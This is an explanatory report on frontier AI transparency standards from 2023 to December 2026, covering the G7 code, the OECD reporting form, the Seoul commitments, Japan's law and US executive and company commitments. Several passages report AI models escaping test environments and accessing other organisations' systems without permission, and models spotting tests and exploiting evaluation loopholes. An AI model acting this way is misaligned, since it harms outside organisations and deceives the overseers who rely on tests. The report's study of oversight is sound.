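# Transparency standards for frontier AI: what allied governments have proposed and what they would require

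## What frontier AI transparency standards cover

Frontier AI transparency standards are rules and promises about what developers of frontier models disclose about them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its day, such as the larger models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its developer is the company that trains it, not a firm that builds products on it. The standards cover much the same subjects: how much computing power went into the model, how the developer tested it for dangers, what it can and cannot do, what protections it has, and what has gone wrong.

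Governments began writing these standards in 2023. By early December 2026, the standards included a European statute, laws in California, New York and South Korea, a G7 code of conduct, several rounds of company promises, and two declarations that national leaders signed seven weeks apart that autumn.

The usual argument for transparency standards is that developers know more about their models than governments do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, points out that developers have reasons to withhold important information, and that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be after release. Governments therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which they may write useless or harmful rules if they act early but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof.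 Disclosure partly resolves this dilemma by producing evidence before governments have to decide what to forbid.

### How developers make a frontier model, and what they learn on the way

A developer starts by collecting and filtering a very large body of text, code, images and other data. In pre-training, a neural network processes that data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network, the "weights", to reduce its mistakes. A frontier run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions, work through problems in steps, operate software and refuse certain requests. Staff test the resulting model, add filters and monitoring, and often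 use it inside the company before release. At release, some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

At each of these steps, the developer learns something that outsiders do not. Before pre-training, it knows how large a run it plans. During the run, its staff can test unfinished versions and see abilities appear. After post-training, they can compare the public version with one that never refuses, to learn what a user could get by breaking the safeguards. Weeks of internal use then show the developer how the model performs real work, sometimes with access to the company's own code and machines. After release, outsiders can learn more because academics and rivals can test the model themselves, but only the developer has logs of what its users ask for. If the model is open-weight,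 even the developer cannot see all its uses, because people can run it where nobody monitors it, and nobody can recall it after release.

The stage at which a developer discloses matters more than it used to. According to the same report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs, and less from scaling up pre-training. A description of the model at the end of pre-training can therefore be out of date by release. But most early instruments focus on release. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compares eight policy frameworks as they stood in 2024 and lists only two with a duty specific to the research and development stage: the EU's AI Act and a US executive order that is no longer in force. Under both, the information went to a government rather than the public.

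### The kinds of disclosure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Meta reported in 2024 that its largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. OpenAI withheld the equivalent number from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Training compute is a rough indicator of capability, but it matters mostly because governments use it to decide which models face additional requirements. According to Partnership on AI, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP for the stricter duties in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP for reporting under the US executive order. Meta's model was therefore at nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the US one.

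Safety test results mean little without the methods behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Anyone acting on that number would need to know how many attempts the agent had, which tools it could use, and whether the flaws were already public. Methods also matter because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a reassuring score may reflect only how a model behaves when it detects a test.

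Disclosures about capabilities and limits describe what a model can do, where it fails and which uses it does not suit. Sometimes developers can honestly report only that they are unsure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Several other developers reached similar conclusions about their own models that year.

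Safeguards are the protections a developer puts around a model. In the same announcement, Anthropic described filters that check conversations for weapons-related content in real time, and tighter security against theft of the weights. Developers usually combine several safeguards. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of combining protections in training, deployment and monitoring after release, so that one failure does less damage. An outsider who knows about the filters but not the monitoring can overestimate or underestimate the overall protection.

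Incidents are events that caused serious harm or nearly did. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers, whom it judged to be working for the Chinese state, had used its coding tool to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It had detected the activity in mid-September. Besides such misuse by people, governments now worry about incidents in which the model itself does something its developer did not intend. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which leaders signed in September 2026, referred to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. Definitions of a serious incident and deadlines for reporting one vary a good deal between regimes.

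### Documents and readers

Most of this information appears in a few kinds of document. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A system card is a public report on one model, usually issued at release, that describes its capabilities, limits, tests and safeguards. Readers can compare the card with the framework to see whether the developer ran the tests it had promised. An incident report is written after something has gone wrong and may never become public.

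Partnership on AI found that the eight frameworks it reviewed often called for technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets and incident reports, but gave little detail on the content or format of each. Two developers could therefore both comply but produce documents that cannot be compared. Partnership on AI recommended common requirements for the main documents, and saw agreeing on which models the rules cover as an early step towards them.

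The audience for a disclosure matters as much as its content. Publication lets journalists, researchers, customers and competitors check a developer's claims, but a full public account of a model's safeguards would also help people trying to defeat them. A filing with a government can include more detail, but the public must trust officials to read it and act on it. An independent evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the developer, needs access to the model itself as well as documents about it. One law can serve several of these audiences. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer notifies the European Commission of its riskiest models, gives technical information to companies that build on its models, and publishes a summary of its training data. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is both a government body and an evaluator.

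### Which governments

This report uses "allied governments" loosely. The core group is close to the one that signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes them as reasonably aligned geopolitically, which is about right, since not all of them have defence treaties with one another.

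Allied governments act through overlapping groups. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part) produced the first international code of conduct for advanced AI developers. The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, have long shared secrets. The European Union is the only one of these groups that can legislate for its members. National AI institutes do the technical work. By August 2024 the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and Canada each had one, and the EU's AI Office did a similar job. Their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

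More governments joined in autumn 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders or foreign ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission as launch signatories. One of the countries is Kazakhstan, which belongs to a Russian-led military alliance. Freedom House's *Kazakhstan* (2026) scores it 23 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties and describes its elections as "neither free nor fair". Türkiye, another signatory, is a NATO ally but also the only country in Europe rated Not Free in Freedom House's *Regional Trends* (2026). Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which also signed, are monarchies in a region that the same survey describes as dominated by entrenched authoritarian rule. Bahrain later signed the Paris Declaration in November. The United States, home to most of the leading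 developers, is on neither list of signatories.

Which governments join matters more for some kinds of disclosure than for others. People in Kazakhstan can read a published system card whether or not their government signs anything. But a group that includes authoritarian governments would have to decide who can see confidential findings about how a model could help an attacker. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* says that, in general, a small, like-minded group can move faster than a worldwide one but has less legitimacy.

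### Declaration, commitment, standard, law

A political declaration records what governments intend, but nobody can take a signatory to court over it. The wording also usually leaves signatories some discretion. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), for example, developers commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, but to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The declaration is not purely governmental, since the heads of nine companies signed it alongside nine governments.

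A voluntary commitment is a promise by companies, often one that a government has negotiated. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reports that fifteen American companies made such promises in 2023 and that Apple joined a year later. Under the Trump administration, six companies signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They signed it on 29 September 2026. Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The weakness of any voluntary commitment is that a company that breaks it mainly risks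 embarrassment.

Diplomats use the word "standard" for almost any shared expectation, and "transparency standards" has that broad sense. The term "technical standard" is narrower and means a detailed written specification of how to do something, such as run a test or manage a risk. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) produce technical standards by consensus, with industry in the lead. ISO typically revises a standard every five years, which is very slow for AI, and keeps most of its standards behind a paywall. Technical standards are voluntary until a legislature refers to them in a law. The EU has taken that route with the AI Act, and European standards bodies are drafting the technical detail.

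A law creates duties that a public authority can enforce. According to a commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the London research institute BISI, the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act begin on 2 August 2026, two years after the Act came into force. Binding rules do not always last longer than voluntary ones, however. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report large training runs and test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The voluntary G7 code, published on the same day as the order, is still in place.

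### Main instruments, 2023 to December 2026

Ten of these fifteen instruments are not binding.

| Date | Instrument | Kind | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | White House commitments by 15 companies | Voluntary commitment | No |
| 30 October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Partly, until January 2025 |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Voluntary code | No |
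| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Political declaration | No |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Political declaration | No |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Voluntary commitment | No |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act comes into force | Law | Yes |
| February 2025 | OECD reporting form for the G7 code | Voluntary reporting | No |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code under the AI Act | No |
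| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 signed | Law | Yes |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act signed | Law | Yes |
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect | Law | Yes |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Political declaration | No |
| 29 September 2026 | Joint Commitment of six companies with the White House | Voluntary commitment | No |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Declaration | Political declaration with company commitments | No |

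## Voluntary reporting: the G7 code and the Seoul commitments

Some governments think that allies need a common reporting form more than a common law. Governments would agree on the questions, developers would answer them publicly, and readers would enforce the standard. For example, a customer could choose another supplier, or an investor could ask why a company avoided a question that its rival answered. This approach would need no new regulator or legislation. The G7 has taken it furthest, with a code of conduct in 2023 and a reporting form in 2025. Between the two, sixteen companies made related promises at a summit in Seoul.

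### The Hiroshima code

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its May 2023 summit in Japan and published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* that October. The code lists eleven actions for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", which it does not define by training compute or any other measure. Several of the actions, such as protecting model weights from theft or directing research towards climate and health, have little to do with disclosure.

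Under Action 3, which contains the main disclosure duty, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release and keep it up to date. The report should cover the safety evaluations they ran, the model's capabilities, the limits that affect how people should use it, and its effects in areas such as bias and privacy. It should also give the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A good system card would meet most of these requirements.

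Action 4 covers what developers should share with one another, governments and researchers: evaluation reports, information on dangerous capabilities (including unintended ones), attempts to get around safeguards, and incidents. The code does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, and developers need only inform public authorities "as appropriate". Under Action 5, developers should disclose their risk management policies, which are roughly equivalent to a safety framework. Under Actions 1 and 2, they should also keep some records of tests and reported incidents, but are not asked to publish them. None of the eleven actions mentions training compute.

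The G7 wrote the code as a stopgap "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It also promised tools for monitoring whether organisations followed the code, and that promise led to the reporting form.

### The reporting form

In March 2024 G7 ministers asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, to help with the monitoring. The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven areas.

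| Area | Questions | Example of a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation tests a model before it leaves development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it limits access to unreleased model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it publishes reports on capabilities and limits |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether and how it shares information about incidents |
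| Content authentication | 2 | Whether users can identify AI-generated content |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | What research it funds to reduce social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports digital literacy programmes |

Almost all the questions are about the organisation rather than a particular model. A developer has to say whether it publishes evaluation results, how often it updates them and what kinds of information they include, but it does not have to give the results. It has to say how it shares information about incidents, but not whether it has had any. There is no question about training compute. A developer could therefore answer all 39 questions truthfully without revealing how dangerous its newest model is.

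*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the G7 form is meant to give a view of the whole institution because other documents already describe individual models and datasets. It also says that any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can take part if it is based in an OECD country, a Global Partnership on AI member, or a country that has signed up to the OECD's AI principles.

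The OECD publishes every answer in full under the submitting organisation's name. According to the questions and answers in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that the links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD also states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

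The only sanction is removal from the OECD's public list of participants. The OECD may delist an organisation that goes more than a year without updating its report, ignores a request for more information, knowingly gives inaccurate answers or behaves in a way that contradicts its report. The last two grounds could matter a good deal if someone were looking for violations, but OECD staff do not check the answers and would have to learn of a false one from somebody else.

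### What organisations have filed

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations in eleven countries. Eleven of the organisations are Japanese, ten French and nine American. None is based in Britain or Italy, although both are in the G7. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each filed in 2025 and 2026. Amazon and SoftBank have each filed once, and both reports were more than a year old by then.

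Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral AI are missing from the list. Meta and Mistral helped to design the form, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). The list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. The total of 44 is therefore a poor guide to how much of frontier development the reports cover.

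The answers vary a lot. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the first question, on how the organisation defines and classifies risks, only by referring readers to the company's website: "Please see the 'Risk Identification' section of our Transparency Hub", followed by directions to the right page. Most of Anthropic's other answers take the same form.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is more informative. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, had tested its GPT-4o model before release. It also named two independent labs, METR and Apollo, that had tested a later model, and said what each had tested for. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes teams and procedures at length but has few numbers. Google begins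 its answer to the question of when and how testing takes place in secure environments by saying that "[t]esting is performed in appropriately secured environments."

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages, and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not distinguish current practices from plans. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something but not how. They also noticed that companies under heavy public scrutiny, with ample staff to write answers, sometimes gave less detail than others and referred readers to their own documents.

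Answering with links to other documents defeats the purpose of a common form, which is to let people compare companies' answers. The linked pages can also change after filing, so the report is not a reliable record of what the company said at the time. Linking is not necessarily evasive, since a system card usually contains far more about a model than an answer on a form could.

The OECD released a second version of the form on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is simpler for small firms, covers AI agents, and distinguishes between organisations that develop models, build applications or deploy them. More than fifty organisations, including Mistral, pledged to use it, and about twenty of them had filed by mid-November. Separating the roles should make developers' answers easier to compare. Partnership on AI urged the G7 in 2024 to add detail on thresholds, relevant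 risks and the content of documents, but the OECD has mostly worked on getting more organisations to take part, and it still does not verify their answers.

### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024) also lists Meta and Mistral, neither of which has filed a report with the OECD. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Seoul commitments reach further than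 the G7 form in that they include a Chinese company, whereas no Chinese company has filed an OECD report.

In the main Seoul commitment, companies promised to publish a safety framework and to stop developing a model if they could not reduce its severe risks enough. This is easier to check than most of the Hiroshima code because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, though not whether the company follows it.

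Transparency is the third of three outcomes the signatories accepted. They agreed to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains, however, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Signatories should still give more detail to trusted parties such as governments.

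The first exception is sensible, since some details would help attackers. The second is harder to defend in a system that relies on public disclosure, because the company weighs the interests itself and nobody reviews the result. The promise to share information privately with governments was also weaker than it looked. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited an April report that three of the four developers that had agreed to give AISI access to models before release had not yet done so.

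### Japan's law

Japan is the clearest national example of this approach. It started the Hiroshima process, which now has a "Friends Group" of 57 countries that support it. In February 2026, Japan's communications ministry co-hosted an event in New Delhi about the reporting form. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, participants discussed how voluntary frameworks can help governments learn faster and converge on the rules that matter most.

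Japan's domestic law works in much the same way. The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), usually called the AI Promotion Act, is dated 4 June 2025. One of its basic principles is that measures to ensure transparency in the development and use of AI are necessary because misuse could assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright. The Act leaves the government to work out those measures. A headquarters made up of the prime minister, who chairs it, and every cabinet minister is in charge of strategy.

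Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes the Act's obligations on private businesses, all in Article 7, as limited: a business that uses AI must co-operate with the authorities. The Act also anticipates official guidelines in line with international norms. The detailed expectations for frontier developers therefore come from guidelines and the Hiroshima code, both of which are voluntary. Oh-Ebashi (2025), a Japanese law firm, calls the Act a framework law that sets national policy "instead of imposing specific regulations and penalties".

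In a one-page outline explaining the Act, Japan's Cabinet Office writes that "Japan is lagging behind in AI development and use" and that many citizens are worried about AI. The government wanted to reassure the public without slowing an industry that was already behind. The outline also presents the Act as an addition to existing laws. Japan's position in the market probably matters too, because most leading frontier developers are American or Chinese. Penalties aimed at frontier models would therefore fall mainly on foreign companies, whose products Japan wants its own businesses to use.

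### Can publicity do the enforcing?

The best argument for voluntary reporting is that it already operates across countries that have no shared law. The G7 published its code five months after opening the Hiroshima process, whereas the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two years after its AI Act came into force. The OECD revised its form within sixteen months of launching it, adding AI agents without any change in law. The code also lets each country apply the actions in its own way, so companies under different legal systems can answer the same questions. The United States signed neither of the declarations that other leaders signed in autumn 2026, but four of its leading developers have now reported twice.

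The OECD's *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency* supports this case with comparisons to the voluntary bodies that co-ordinate the internet and to the standardised risk disclosures of large banks. Neither comparison fits very well. Companies follow internet standards because equipment that doesn't meet them may not connect to anything, and banks disclose their risks because regulators require it. A company that gives the OECD a vague answer faces no comparable consequence.

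There is better evidence for a more modest benefit within companies. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 companies to report, and many said that filling in the form had made departments co-ordinate and think about how they managed risk. That could be useful even if nobody outside the company reads the report. However, most of the interviewees had written the reports themselves, and all worked for companies that had chosen to take part.

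The main objection is that companies face no penalty for vague answers. Anthropic gave a list of pointers and OpenAI a fuller account, and both companies received the same listing. Publicity also works only if people know about the framework, and about half of the 110 people from the AI community who answered a survey by Bogen and colleagues had heard of it but did not know it in detail. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of foundation models became less transparent overall in 2025, the form's first year. The form did not cause that decline, but it evidently was too weak to prevent it.

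Defenders reply that tougher treatment would drive volunteers away. Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, found that some objected strongly, and concluded that the framework should give companies "credit for transparency efforts" and leave audits to other schemes. They may be right about the volunteers, but this gives up much of the original idea. Readers can only reward good answers and punish bad ones if they can tell which is which, and some of the companies do not want to be graded. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. That would penalise vague answers without a new statute, but officials would have to judge the answers, which the OECD has declined to do.

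The other reply is that voluntary reporting was never supposed to work alone. The G7 called its code a stopgap. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, that they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them. The first reports suggest that law is already having some effect, since companies filling in the G7's voluntary form cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern their AI (Hersey, 2025, *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*).

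## Washington's approach: company commitments, private audits and early government access

The United States required frontier developers to report to the government before any allied government did, but later dropped the requirement. Since January 2025, the federal government has relied mostly on promises from companies, auditors those companies hire, and early access to new models for its own agencies. Officials defend this as a partnership with an industry that leads the world. This approach produces a fair amount of information, but most of it stays inside the companies or the government.

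### The reporting duty of 2023

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as published in the Federal Register, required companies training or planning to train a large enough model to tell the Commerce Department about the work and how they were protecting it from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights and how those holders guarded them. The companies had to share the results of their red-team tests, including tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop and whether it could find and exploit software flaws. Biden based these reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence.

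The order set a general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The reporting duty covered plans as well as finished models, so officials could learn of a training run before it began.

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, would have made this reporting routine. Companies would have reported every quarter on any covered activity under way or planned for the next six months. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation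 and Security* (2026) calls the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful" and contrasts their "top-down regulatory approach" with working alongside industry.

The revocation ended the government's advance notice of large training runs, and nothing the administration has announced since replaces it. The public lost little direct information, because the reports would have gone to officials.

### The June 2026 order and the Anthropic withdrawal

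Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its opening section credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Much of the order concerns cyber defence, such as getting AI security tools to rural hospitals and community banks, and setting up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws.

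Two of the order's provisions bear on disclosure. Agencies must develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that companies may use to measure their models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also work with developers on a voluntary framework that gives the government access to those models up to 30 days before release. The 2023 order was based on the computing power used to train a model, whereas this one is based on what the model can do. Capability is arguably a better guide to danger, but outsiders, who can estimate training compute, cannot run a classified test.

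The order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls (laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners) to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the result is licensing in practice.

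Lawfare's view of the practical effect is convincing. The disclaimer in the June order limits only what officials can do under that order, and the Commerce Department's export powers come from elsewhere. A developer that declines to give early access breaks no rule, but it now knows that the same government can take its best products off the market for nearly three weeks.

### What is known about the testing framework

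On 4 August, officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss how the government would review models before launch. The meeting followed several incidents in which advanced models had apparently gone rogue, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same day that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know its details.

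A coalition of advocates wrote to Trump on 9 September, welcoming the administration's efforts on AI but urging it to release the framework and develop it in the open (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration had done neither by early November, when The Information published a story headlined *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

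The public therefore knows that the framework is voluntary, that it grew out of worries about cyberattacks, and roughly which companies have seen it. But the public and smaller developers that were not at the August meeting do not know what score makes a model "covered", which tests agencies run during the early-access period, or what officials do if a model performs badly.

### The Joint Commitment of 29 September

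Press reports use two names for the administration's best-known safety measure, which has caused some confusion. The document, a page of text with a page of signatures, is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The other name, "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", reflects an order Trump signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

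Trump signed it along with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which made commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, did not sign.

The text starts from the principle that each company must make its own technology safe and earn the trust of customers and the public. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up "four layers of controls and audits". The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

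That last clause responds to real incidents. Mascellino noted that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their intended environments.

In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. In the third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" separately assesses the same controls. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls, the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

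This is how a large company organises its financial controls, and it has some of the same strengths. Internal monitors who worry about a model could report to directors without going through the managers who want to ship it. But the external auditor only assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so an auditor could honestly approve weak controls that worked as designed.

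The document does not define a frontier model, set a compute threshold or include penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

### The December deadlines

A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, was responsible for putting the Joint Commitment into practice. Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). It had formally adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

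The September text had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, and the White House published a timetable that evening. The first two columns below show the deadlines reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | What the public is due to receive |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Nothing |
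| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Nothing |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Nothing |

The later commitments are worded less firmly. Companies agreed to hire an auditor by a fixed date but will only "aim to" have the board committee meet, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it had assessed any of its controls.

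### Who gets the information

The roadmaps are the only item in the timetable that companies have promised to announce. The auditors will report to the board committee, and the companies have not promised to publish the findings, or even a summary, or to send the findings to the government. They have also not committed to disclosing training compute, evaluation results or incidents, so even if they comply fully with the Joint Commitment, outsiders will learn nothing about how dangerous a given model is.

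As a transparency standard, the 2026 text is weaker than the promises that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Those companies agreed to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limits and suitable uses, and to share information about risks with governments, academics and one another. The 2026 text is stronger on internal organisation and adds a layer of independent board oversight.

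The early-access framework gives information to the government, and a small part of it may reach the public as reassurance. After the 3 December meeting, for example, the White House said that officials and companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may well be right, but the statement included no evidence for it, so people who run encrypted systems have to decide for themselves how much to trust it.

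Americans also learn a good deal about frontier models in other ways. Developers publish system cards, and state laws in California and New York require some disclosure, although the administration has tried to override such laws. Companies that sell shares must warn investors about risks. Basu reported that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing referred to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and to possible real-world harm from errors or misalignment in autonomous systems. But securities law protects investors, so a prospectus is a poor substitute for a safety report on a particular model.

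### The companies' own plans

Several company chiefs have asked the administration for more than it was prepared to give. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for national and international standards for frontier AI. OpenAI also asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for self-improving AI systems. Amodei has been the most insistent of the chiefs on slowing frontier development, and after signing the Joint Commitment he said that ways of dealing with the risks were "still under discussion".

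Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. The body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. If it works, it could fill some of the larger gaps in the Joint Commitment, which has no common test, no incident reporting and no way to distinguish good auditors from those who simply go along with the company.

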